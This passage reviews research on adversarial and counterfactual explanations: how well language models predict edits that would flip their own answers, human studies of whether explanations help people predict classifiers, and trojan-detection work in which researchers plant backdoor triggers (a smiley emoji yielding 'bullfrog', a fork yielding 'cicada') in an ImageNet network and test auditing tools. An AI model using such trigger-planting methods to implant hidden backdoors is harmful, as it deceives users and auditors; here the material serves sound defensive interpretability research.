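They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. Suppose a house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the smallest change that raises a model's answer above $1.5 million is enlarging the house to 5,000 square feet. Areas run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the change in area is 2,000 ÷ 9,500, or 0.21. The other three features stay the same, so the average over all four is 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest possible house, with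 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, its answer still rises above $1.5 million, but the distance is 0.64, which is 0.59 more than necessary.

OpenAI's o3 proposed that largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price. The table gives averages over all seven models. Overshoot is measured only for edits that worked, as a share of the largest possible distance.

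| Task | Request | Edits that changed the answer | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any edit | 97% | 13% |
| Income | Smallest edit | 36% | 2% |
| House prices | Any edit | 96% | 36% |
| House prices | Smallest edit | 20% | 3% |
| Heart disease | Any edit | 98% | 36% |
| Heart disease | Smallest edit | 27% | 2% |

The models' replies were usually true when they could make any edit, but they were nearly useless. For example, everyone already expects the largest possible house to be expensive. When the models had to make the smallest edit, most replies were false, typically because they changed too little. A doctor who believed such a reply would think the patient was closer to a low-risk rating than they were. On average, the models found a smallest working edit for only 15% of inputs.

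Mayne and colleagues investigated why the edits failed. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of the failed edits failed under every wording, so unstable answers were not the cause in that case. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four houses, yet only 40% of its smallest edits worked on the house task, so arithmetic was not the main problem either. In 30 written reasoning traces from one DeepSeek model, they found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer, and it often treated the boundary as belonging to some other system. Instructing the model to make such predictions raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

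They suggest that training is responsible, since standard methods never reward a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. New training objectives would probably be needed. The models they studied date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (September 2026) asked ten open models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for minimal edits to film reviews and inference examples that would change the model's own answer. Larger models did much better. With the basic prompt, the share of film-review edits that succeeded rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Across all settings, each doubling in size went with a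 gain of about 12 percentage points.

The two sets of results probably measure different abilities. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts, "dull, predictable" becomes "engaging, enjoyable". That edit reverses the review's meaning, so it should flip any competent classifier, and a model that understands reviews can produce it without predicting its own behavior. The exact area at which a model starts to call a house expensive, however, is specific to that model. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text the edits kept, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

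They also asked each model to name the decisive words before editing them. In most settings, more of the edits then fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. But compared with the basic prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 of 20 settings and fell in nine, including all six that involved the three largest Qwen models. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to people without describing the model any better.

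### Why a self-reported edit needs a test

The MiCE search returns an edit only after running the classifier on the edited text and confirming that the answer changed. Every returned edit therefore changes the answer, at least if the classifier is deterministic. The check does not establish that the edit preserves the meaning or that a person will draw the right lesson from it.

When a language model suggests an edit that would change its answer, it is only predicting the edit's effect. The same network produces both the answer and the edit, but writing "at 110 I would have answered low risk" doesn't involve running the model on a patient with a blood pressure of 110. Someone has to test the edited input in a new conversation, because the original answer and the request for a different one could influence the result. Models whose answers vary from run to run require more than one trial.

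This test takes little computation, and it suggests a better use for self-generated edits. A language model can propose many candidates, and a program can discard those that fail. The model then serves as the editor does in MiCE, and its lack of self-knowledge wastes computing time instead of misleading the user. Testing can also shorten a successful edit, by undoing its changes one at a time and keeping only those needed to change the answer. But this can miss a smaller edit that uses different words. Mayne and colleagues could rule out smaller edits only because they had each model's answer to every possible input.

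## Tests of whether people predict the model better

A program can check whether an edit changes a model's answer, but only an experiment with people can show whether seeing the edit helps them predict the model's next answer. The fourth premise of the case for adversarial explanations is that it does. Very few experiments have shown people edits found by adversarial search and then tested their predictions. Most of the evidence concerns related explanations, such as counterfactuals, saliency maps and highlighted words.

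### How people predict a classifier by default

Someone who knows nothing about a classifier can still predict its answers by working out the right answer and assuming the classifier will give it. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*. They showed people photographs and asked which of two labels a standard ImageNet classifier had chosen. For one picture of a barn, the classifier had answered "flagpole".

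The classifier was wrong in two thirds of the trials, so a person who knew every right answer and always expected the classifier to give it would predict only a third of the classifier's answers correctly.

| Correct predictions | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always projects the right answer | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Someone who guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
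| 76 people without explanations | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| 66 people with examples and saliency maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

The other columns show that people without explanations mostly expected the classifier to give the right answer, although their overall score looks like guessing. The better people knew a category, the more often they predicted the classifier's correct answers and missed its errors.

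The explanations helped people predict the classifier's errors but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. General doubt about the classifier can't fully explain this, because doubt increased more when the classifier was wrong. With explanations, the share of trials in which people expected the right answer fell from 85.3% to about 79% when the classifier was right, and from 67.5% to about 56% when it was wrong. Some of the gain may have come from a direct hint, because one of the saliency maps was for the photograph whose label people had to predict.

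Adversarial examples seem well suited to breaking people's habit of projecting their own judgments onto the classifier, because in each one the classifier's answer changes while the right answer stays the same. But viewers might learn only that the classifier makes strange mistakes, and to predict its answers they would also need to know which mistakes it makes.

### Photographs that fool the classifier

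*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people foresee a classifier's confident mistakes. A natural adversarial image is an unaltered photograph that a classifier confidently mislabels. The study used these images as prediction targets rather than as explanations. It split 160 people into four equal groups and asked them to predict which of two labels a classifier would choose for 89 photographs.

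Folke and colleagues report the results as coefficients of a logistic regression. Converted into probabilities for a typical participant and category, they give these chances of a correct prediction:

| Explanation | Classifier right | Wrong on an ordinary photograph | Wrong on a natural adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
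| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

The paper's text describes the benefit of saliency maps on adversarial images as about four times that of examples, but the coefficients (1.01 and 0.46) suggest it was about twice as large. Even the best group only reached chance accuracy on these images. The maps took people from usually being wrong about the classifier to being undecided, which helps someone decide when to check its work but falls well short of knowing what it will answer.

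Folke and colleagues suggest that the maps helped most on adversarial images because they show the classifier responding to odd parts of the picture. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), which used the same kind of task, casts some doubt on whether adversarial images differ from ordinary ones in this way. The researchers found no clear distinction in pilot work between mistakes on adversarial and ordinary photographs, and they combined the two in their main study.

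### Showing people a path to the boundary

The test closest to adversarial explanations is one of five that Hase and Bansal ran in 2020. Their "decision boundary" method makes many altered versions of an input, keeps those that change the classifier's answer, and picks the one with the fewest edits. It then orders these edits into a path, at each step choosing the edit that changes the classifier's score least. A person sees at most the last four steps of the path, with the score at each.

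For instance, a classifier rated this sentence from a film review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The path from it ended at a sentence the classifier rated negative: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." The edits are easy to see, but the second sentence is so odd that people might disagree about its correct label.

The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one that predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000. They took forward and counterfactual simulation tests, first without explanations, then again after receiving them. In the forward test, they studied the same 16 inputs before each round of predictions.

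| Test | Change in accuracy after seeing paths (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.9 | −15 to +11 |
| Income records | +5.3 | −5 to +15 |
| Forward simulation, both datasets | −0.9 | −13 to +11 |
| Counterfactual simulation, both datasets | +2.5 | −9 to +14 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and the intervals are wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a substantial loss. The study therefore gives no evidence that the paths help, but it doesn't rule out that they do. Only two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one on average. LIME raised accuracy on income records by 11.3 points, and a method that compares the input with a typical case, or prototype, raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5.

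One test item shows why a path can fail even when people understand every step. Participants had to predict the classifier's answer to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it rated negative. After they saw explanations of the original sentence, only seven of their 13 responses were correct across all methods. Hase and Bansal point out that it is hard to tell whether this sentence resembles the "sappy" one in any way that affects the classifier's answer. The person knows one set of edits that changes the answer and has to judge a different set, which is the third premise of the argument.

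Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. These ratings did not predict whether they then answered correctly. On film reviews, an increase from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The prototype method received the lowest average rating on income records, although it was the only method with a clear gain in counterfactual simulation. Asking people whether an altered picture looks meaningful therefore can't replace testing their predictions.

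### Searching for the boundary by hand

In the hotel review study by Arora and colleagues, participants made the adversarial edits themselves. The study divided its 173 participants into groups of about 25, and each participant worked for about 90 minutes. They practised on 20 reviews, with explanations for all but the control groups, then took a test on ten others without explanations. They tried 7.5 edits per review on average, so a typical participant saw the classifier's response to about 225 edited texts.

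One of the two classifiers used the language model BERT. The control group correctly predicted its label for 57.1% of reviews, compared with 50% for random guessing. Repeatedly probing the classifier had evidently not taught them to simulate it, but two facts weaken this result as evidence against adversarial explanations. The figure includes predictions from the start of the session, and most of the participants' edits failed to change the label, so they saw many inputs near each review but few on the other side of the boundary.

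No explanation reliably improved prediction, but one of them helped people edit:

| Explanation during practice | Correct predictions | Labels flipped in the test | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| Words highlighted by LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Words highlighted by integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Words highlighted by a linear copy | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
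| The same, with a list of cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

Integrated gradients adds up a model's gradients along a line from a neutral input to the real one. Arora and colleagues made the linear copy by training a simple classifier on BERT's answers to about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. The list contained the 20 words that the copy associated most strongly with each label, and about one edit in five used a listed word.

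The group with the list flipped two and a half times as many labels as the control group but predicted no better. This fits Arora and colleagues' argument that a few associations are enough for editing but not for prediction. People were no better at predicting the study's other classifier, which was linear, even after seeing its actual weights during practice. They predicted 54.5% of its answers correctly, compared with 53.1% for their control group.

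An adversarial example also concerns only one input, whereas the list summarises associations across thousands of reviews. Participants who saw only local highlights from LIME or integrated gradients had to work out such associations themselves, and they gained no measurable advantage in the test.

### Small changes in a simple world

People seem to benefit from boundary crossings in at least one setting. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people fed a pack of imaginary aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree based on a hidden rule then determined whether the pack grew or shrank. Plant 2 helped only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5.

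The game lasted 12 rounds, and after every second round participants saw which choices would have produced better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, the smallest changes to their own choices, while the other saw plausible ones taken from the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to work better by showing people what typical good meals looked like.

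Instead, the group with the closest counterfactuals pulled ahead late in the game, and in the last round its packs were larger by 1.1 standard deviations. The groups' progress differed significantly (p = 0.017), but the effect over the whole game was small (partial eta squared = 0.029), and their average pack sizes across all rounds did not differ significantly. The analysis excluded 26 of the 100 participants for failing attention or data quality checks, 10 from one group and 16 from the other, which adds some uncertainty.

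The better players had not necessarily understood the model better. When Kuhl and colleagues asked which plants mattered, the group with the closest counterfactuals averaged 2.9 correct judgements out of five, not significantly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The other group averaged 3.2, which was significantly more, although the two groups did not differ reliably. A player could do well by copying the suggested change in the next round, and players never had to predict the result of an unfamiliar meal.

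*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), an earlier experiment with the same game, found that people who saw counterfactuals did better than people who saw no explanation. In both results, the task avoids two of the main obstacles to adversarial explanations, because a change from two leaves to four is easy to read and people have no beliefs about what aliens eat that could interfere with learning the model.

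### Counterfactual pictures against ordinary pictures

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked whether counterfactual pictures teach people more than looking at a classifier's answers. They built a classifier for two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, that differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also correlated with the right answer, so the classifier learned to use them a little.

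The counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, which can run backwards from internal features to a picture. The researchers moved an image's features in the direction that changes the classifier's score, then ran the network backwards to produce the counterfactual. The changes therefore came from the classifier itself, without a separate image generator that might add or hide something. A comparison group saw 50 ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's score. A third group saw highlighted "concepts" that an algorithm had found inside the network.

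After watching tutorials and studying the pictures, participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The analysis covered 192 of the 240 people who completed the study.

| Attribute | Relevant | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with sorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
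| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference between these two groups was not significant. The concepts group got about 32% right, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Counterfactuals helped people notice the role of colour, which was hard to spot in the sorted pictures because animals of every colour appeared in both classes. But they also led some people to think the background mattered. The background's colour shifted by about a tenth as much as the animal's, and of the 21 people who mentioned seeing this, 12 called the background relevant.

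Those 12 were partly right, because when Sixt and colleagues varied only the background, 2.6% of the classifier's answers changed, compared with 3.9% for block shape. But changes to the background had no consistent direction, so knowing about them would hardly help anyone predict an answer. An adversarial explanation of a photograph can create the same problem on a larger scale, because a viewer may see many small changes at once and have to decide which matter.

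The study measured whether people could identify relevant attributes, not whether they could predict the classifier's answers. Chen and colleagues treat such judgements as a coarse measure of how well people understand the model. The comparison with sorted pictures is still valuable because every adversarial explanation also shows a viewer the classifier's answer to an additional input, and people may learn as much from an additional ordinary input.

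### What an explanation can tell people

A theorem and its counterpart by Chen and colleagues help to separate what is impossible from what has merely not worked so far. Both theorems concern an explanation derived from the model alone, and a person's understanding of one particular input:

- If the person can't see the model's answer, the explanation can improve their prediction of that answer.
- If the person can see the model's answer, the explanation can't improve their judgement of the right answer or of whether the model is wrong, beyond what seeing the answer already tells them. This holds unless the person has relevant intuitions about the task.

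The first theorem holds because both the explanation and the hidden answer depend on the model, so the explanation carries information about the answer. The second holds because the explanation adds no information about the truth once the input and the model are fixed. Its proof also assumes that the model already gives the best answer its information allows. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and sees that a model relied on "basketball" to file an article under sports. The alien learns something about the model but cannot judge whether basketball is a sport.

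People can use their intuitions to fill in what an explanation leaves out. For example, someone who sees that a classifier called a hotel review fake because it contains "Chicago" may suspect an error, since a city's name seems a poor reason.

The first theorem shows what is possible for someone who uses all the available information rationally, but it doesn't show that real people will do so. It applies to both adversarial explanations and saliency maps, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

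Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, which they say doesn't directly validate the theorems. Participants judged whether people earned over $50,000 after seeing an invented model's answer, with either education or age highlighted as its reason. The profiles were difficult cases, such as a 24-year-old with a master's degree. For 106 participants, the labels "feature A" and "feature B" replaced "education" and "age", so they could hardly use what they knew about incomes. These participants agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the others.

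Among the other participants, 70 believed that income rises with both features and that education matters more. Their agreement depended much more on the model's answer than on its explanation:

| Model's answer | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Followed education | Education | 90.7% |
| Followed education | Age | 83.6% |
| Went against education | Age | 25.0% |
| Went against education | Education | 22.1% |

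Changing the explanation while keeping the answer fixed moved agreement by about 7 points in one case and 3 in the other. Changing the answer moved it by around 60. People were judging the income themselves, not predicting the model, but the result shows that an explanation may have little influence when people already hold a strong belief.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a classifier's labels for photographs were right, including some photographs with adversarial perturbations. On perturbed photographs of everyday things, people who also saw three similar training images were right 75.1% of the time, about 4 percentage points more than those who saw only the classifier's confidence. On perturbed photographs of dogs, explanations tended to make people accept the wrong breed.

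Most people know everyday objects much better than dog breeds, so the difference fits the role of intuition in the second theorem. However, the training images are a partial exception to the theorem because their correct labels give information about the right answers. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a heatmap that marked the most noticeable object without using the classifier. Its users scored 72.1% over all the everyday pictures, almost the same as the 72.6% for Grad-CAM. Little of a heatmap's benefit may therefore come from information about the classifier.

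People can also do the reverse of belief projection and treat a fact about the model as a fact about the world. In two experiments in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, people who saw counterfactual explanations of salary predictions gave higher estimates of how strongly the features cause salaries. Seeing the predictions alone did not raise these estimates. Similarly, a viewer could come to believe something false about a disease from an adversarial explanation that correctly describes a medical classifier.

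### Why the results differ

Belief projection explains much of the variation between these studies. If people start by assuming that the model will give the right answer, an explanation can improve their predictions only where the model is wrong, and any doubt it creates will make their predictions less accurate where it is right. The average result then depends on how often the model is wrong in the test.

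The figures from Yang and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their explanations raised accuracy by 11.4 points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by 6.4 when the classifier was right. If those effects stayed the same in other tests, the overall change would be:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Change in prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two thirds, as in the experiment | +5.5 points |
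| Half, as in a balanced test | +2.5 points |
| One tenth | −4.6 points |

The explanations would help only if the classifier were wrong more than about 36% of the time. Hase and Bansal also tested far too few people to detect a gain of 2.5 points in a balanced test. Studies that report only an overall average can therefore disagree even if the explanations affect people the same way.

In the alien game, the model's answer was the only right one and players had no earlier beliefs to overcome, so every useful counterfactual could improve their play. Spotting fake hotel reviews is almost as unfamiliar a task, since people can identify them only about 60% of the time. But a review contains many words, and what people learn from one review seldom applies to the next. The list of cue words helped with editing because it gave people patterns that apply across reviews.

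The same reasoning may explain why Hase and Bansal found somewhat better results for income records than for film reviews. Every record has the same columns, so what people learn about education applies to all of them, whereas what they learn about the word "bittersweet" rarely applies to another review. But the difference for decision boundary paths was well within the margin of error, and these studies also differ in their participants, training and measures. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and nobody has tested it by varying one of these conditions at a time.

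### The missing experiment

Searches, including one limited to work from 2025 onwards, found no controlled comparison between showing people adversarial explanations from a robust model and showing them no explanation. The nearest study of robust models is still the small pilot in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, which did not test whether people predicted the model better.

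Recent experiments test how well people predict a model when they are given other kinds of explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learn to predict how a simulated AI classifies time-series graphs. They see heatmaps that overlap the region that actually determines the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares rules with numerical weights as explanations, and also tests whether people can change one attribute so that the AI's prediction changes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tests how well people predict a language model's behavior before and after they see its own explanations. All three designs could also be used to test adversarial examples as explanations.

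A direct test would need at least three groups, all of which study the same photographs with a robust network's answers:

1. One group also sees an altered version of each photograph, produced by an adversarial search on that network, with the network's answer to it.
2. Another group sees an additional ordinary photograph in place of each altered one, again with the network's answer.
3. The last group sees altered photographs from a search on a different robust network, with that network's answers hidden.

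The ordinary photographs control for the number of answers people see, and the photographs from the other network control for the general impression that altered pictures create. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) shows why such a control matters. In some of its conditions, people given saliency maps that did not depend on the classifier predicted it worse than people given no explanation.

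Participants would then predict the network's answers to new photographs without explanations on the screen. The network should get half of these photographs wrong, and researchers should report the results for each half separately. Participants should also say what each photograph shows, so that researchers can tell whether they understand the network better or see the photographs differently. Some photographs should test particular lessons from the explanations. The explanations by Woods and colleagues suggested that water counts as evidence for a shark, so the test might include a surfboard in open water and another on a lawn.

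The number of people matters too. Suppose each participant makes 32 predictions and scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 5² ≈ 63 people

Hase and Bansal averaged about four tests for each combination of method and dataset, but they measured the same people repeatedly, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

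Researchers could first check whether the pictures contain enough information to be worth testing. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trains a machine-learning model on the same information participants would see and measures how well it predicts the answers. If even this simulated participant gains nothing from an explanation, people probably won't either. If it does gain, people still might not, because they can project their own beliefs onto the model or overlook a small change, and the simulation doesn't. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used in place of participants can predict another model's answers without using the explanation.

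If the first group did better than the second but no better than the third, people would have learned what robust networks have in common rather than what is peculiar to this one. The same participants could also try to predict an ordinary, more accurate network trained on the same photographs. That would show whether anything they learned from the robust network carries over to the kind of model most organisations would choose.

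## Tests of whether people find the model's flaws

Finding a model's flaws is a different skill from predicting its answers. Someone who discovers that a classifier labels any photograph containing a smiley emoji as "bullfrog" has found a serious flaw, but the discovery won't help them predict its answers for photographs without the emoji. Someone who predicts nearly every answer correctly may also never see an input that triggers the flaw. If a flaw affects one photograph in 10,000, knowing about it can raise a person's forward simulation score by at most 0.01 percentage points. Adversarial explanations could therefore help people find flaws even if they do little to improve prediction.

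### Why researchers plant flaws

There is no complete list of an ordinary classifier's flaws, so nobody can count the ones people missed. Researchers get around this by planting flaws, called trojans. They choose a trigger and a wrong answer, train the model to give that answer when the trigger is present, and can then check whether a person's guess about the trigger is right. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* points out that looking for a trojan resembles looking for an unknown bug, because ordinary test photographs usually don't contain the trigger and so don't reveal the flaw.

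Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a standard ImageNet classifier. They altered a small share of the training photographs or their labels and trained the network on the whole set for two more rounds. The trojans were of three kinds, with four of each:

- **Patch:** a small picture pasted anywhere in the photograph. A smiley emoji produces the answer "bullfrog".
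- **Style:** a texture applied to the whole photograph. Elephant skin produces "ice cream".
- **Natural feature:** an object that was already in the photograph. A fork produces "cicada". For these trojans, the researchers changed only labels, on about one photograph in 1,500.

Half of the patch and style triggers work on any photograph, and the other half only on photographs of one class. A green star, for example, makes the network label a wallet "orangutan". To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also added the star to photographs of other things and left their labels unchanged. After the extra training, the network's accuracy on normal photographs was 2.9 percentage points lower.

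The patches produced the planted answer in 92% to 98% of test photographs and the styles in 82% to 100%, but the natural features did so in only 31% to 43%. So someone could correctly identify the fork trojan and still not know which photographs will trigger it, as with the "Which" rule for picture questions.

### What 1,000 people recognised

Casper and colleagues compared nine tools that create or select pictures to reveal what a network responds to. Two make feature-level adversaries, one by adjusting an image generator's inner values for each patch and the other by retraining the generator to produce many different patches. SNAFUE selects natural pictures. Another tool makes ordinary adversarial patches, and TABOR comes from security research on reconstructing triggers. The other four use versions of feature visualisation, which generates a picture that strongly activates part of the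 network. Casper and colleagues generated or selected 100 pictures per trojan with each tool and kept the ten with the best loss.

They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For every trojan, participants chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning.

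The table gives the percentage of people who chose the right trigger. It includes results for the best of the four visualisation methods, which generates a picture for the target class.

| Trigger | Class visualisation | Adjusted generator | Retrained generator | SNAFUE | All nine tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji (patch) | 97 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 70 |
| Clownfish (patch) | 75 | 93 | 10 | 67 | 73 |
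| Green star (patch) | 73 | 37 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Strawberry (patch) | 1 | 10 | 69 | 9 | 35 |
| Jaguar (style) | 21 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Elephant skin (style) | 0 | 16 | 43 | 8 | 4 |
| Jellybeans (style) | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Wood grain (style) | 0 | 26 | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| Fork (natural feature) | 83 | 98 | 1 | 71 | 88 |
| Apple (natural feature) | 69 | 61 | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| Sandwich (natural feature) | 25 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
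| Donut (natural feature) | 4 | 61 | 86 | 45 | 45 |
| **Average** | **37** | **47** | **42** | **39** | **49** |

SNAFUE and the two kinds of feature-level adversary were the best single tools, but none reached 50%. Ordinary adversarial patches averaged 30%, TABOR 18%, and the other three visualisation methods between 12% and 24%. All nine tools together did slightly better than the best single one, but the difference was not significant.

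Results differed greatly between kinds of trojan, which the averages don't show. For natural features, the adjusted generator helped 80% of people find the trigger, and SNAFUE helped 77%. For styles, both methods did no better than guessing. Without the style trojans, the adjusted generator would have scored 65% in the survey.

Some tools also misled people. Only one person in 100 recognised the fork from the retrained generator's pictures, whereas random guessing would have given 12 or 13 correct answers. The pictures must have resembled one of the wrong options more closely. An engineer who trusted them would have looked for the wrong flaw, which could be worse than having no pictures.

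A user who knew which single tool to trust for each trojan would have scored 72%, compared with 49% for people who saw the pictures from all the tools. With a real flaw, nobody knows in advance which tool that is. Combining the tools can even hide a good clue. 86% of people identified the donut when they saw only the retrained generator's pictures, but only 45% did when they saw those pictures among all the others.

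Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right option was no higher than 21% for any tool, and its three lowest averages were for the three tools that had helped people most.

### How far the survey carries over to real flaws

A person can choose the right option even when the pictures show nothing useful. TABOR's pictures looked essentially like random noise, yet 45% of people matched them to jellybeans, the highest score for any style trojan. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise merely looked more like jellybeans than like the alternatives. Showing another group pictures made from the network before the researchers planted any trojans would have measured how often such coincidences happen.

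Participants said what the pictures resembled. They didn't have to work out that a sandwich makes this network output "cellphone", or predict in which photographs that would happen. The survey therefore tests the first two premises of the case for adversarial explanations, that people can interpret the pictures and that the pictures show something true about the model. It doesn't test whether people can apply what they learn to other inputs.

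The researchers also told the tools which wrong answer to aim for, information an auditor would not have. Someone auditing an unfamiliar ImageNet classifier would have to investigate 1,000 possible wrong answers, or 999,000 combinations of class and wrong answer if the flaw affected only one class of photograph, as the green star does. An automatic search could go through many of these, but a person would then have to pick out the planted flaw from a very large number of ordinary confusions.

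Casper and colleagues acknowledge that 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey are a narrow basis for judging a tool. They also note that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real flaws may be much harder to find. Even with these trojans, SNAFUE returned the right patch trigger among its top ten pictures in only two of four cases when they added the triggers themselves to its candidate pictures.

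### Saliency maps on the same trojans

A saliency map can mark a trigger only if someone already has a photograph that contains it. Casper and colleagues supplied such photographs when they tested 16 saliency methods on the patch trojans in two networks. For 100 of these photographs, they measured how closely each map matched the position of the patch. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph without using the network.

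Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. This method covers each part of the image in turn and records how the network's output changes. Five others, including LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including integrated gradients and a variant of Grad-CAM, did not.

Casper and colleagues conclude from this that tools that generate features achieve more with less information. The finding is evidence against using saliency maps for debugging, but the two tests are hard to compare because people judged the generated pictures, whereas a computer scored the saliency maps by their overlap with the whole patch. A map that marked only the smiley emoji's eyes and mouth would score poorly, though a viewer might be able to identify the trigger from it. For a fair comparison, people would have to see the maps and answer the same eight-option question.

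### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became the basis of a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to beat the 49% record by submitting ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 trojans, which the organisers then showed to 100 new people. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe four featured entries. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists them in this order:

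1. **RFLA-Gen2** (Yun and colleagues), which set a new record, retrains an image generator to make feature-level adversaries.
2. **FEUD** (Moore and colleagues) makes an adversarial patch, describes it in words, and uses a diffusion model to turn both into a clearer picture.
3. **TextCAVs** (Nicolson) produces words instead of pictures. It translates each word into a direction inside the network and measures how strongly that direction affects the score for the target class.
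4. **Prototype Generation** (Tagade and Rumbelow) generates pictures that the network strongly associates with the target class.

The two entries that used adversarial patches took the top two places. But the triggers of these 12 trojans were already public, so entrants could tune their methods until the right objects appeared. The organisers required code that reproduced the pictures, which prevented entrants from drawing them by hand but not from this kind of tuning.

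A second challenge avoided this problem. The network also contained four natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Entrants knew that the trojans produced the wrong answers "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" and "punching bag", but had to name the triggers without a list of options. A fifth entrant, Nguyen, used SNAFUE.

| Method | Trigger: spoon | Trigger: carrot | Trigger: chair | Trigger: potted plant | Correct |
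|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

These results are stronger evidence than the multiple-choice scores, because people are unlikely to guess "carrot" by chance. The trojans were also weak. A chair in the photograph made the network output "coho salmon" only 17.6% of the time, yet four of the five entrants found that trojan. However, the guesses came from specialists using their own methods, and each method had only one attempt at each trojan.

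The wrong guesses may have arisen because SNAFUE found real associations that the network had learned from ordinary photographs, not the ones the organisers had planted. Boxing gloves do go with punching bags, and a barrel looks something like a drum. In an audit of an unknown model, a person would have to decide which associations were faults without a list of known faults to check against.

Both methods with a perfect score compared the trojaned network with a normal one. TextCAVs, for instance, ranks words by how much more they affect the trojaned network than an untampered ImageNet network. This effectively removes ordinary associations such as boxing gloves, but the auditor of a naturally flawed model seldom has a version without the flaw. Another model trained on the same photographs would probably share any bias that came from them, so the comparison would hide it. TextCAVs does not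 use adversarial examples, so its success shows that other methods can do just as well when entrants look for nameable objects.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), FEUD's caption for the fork trojan mentions a fork twice, and its caption for the donut trojan describes three donuts in a bag. Its caption for the apple trojan describes someone holding "a blue and green object". A reader would immediately identify the fork and donut trojans from these captions, but would not be able to identify the apple.

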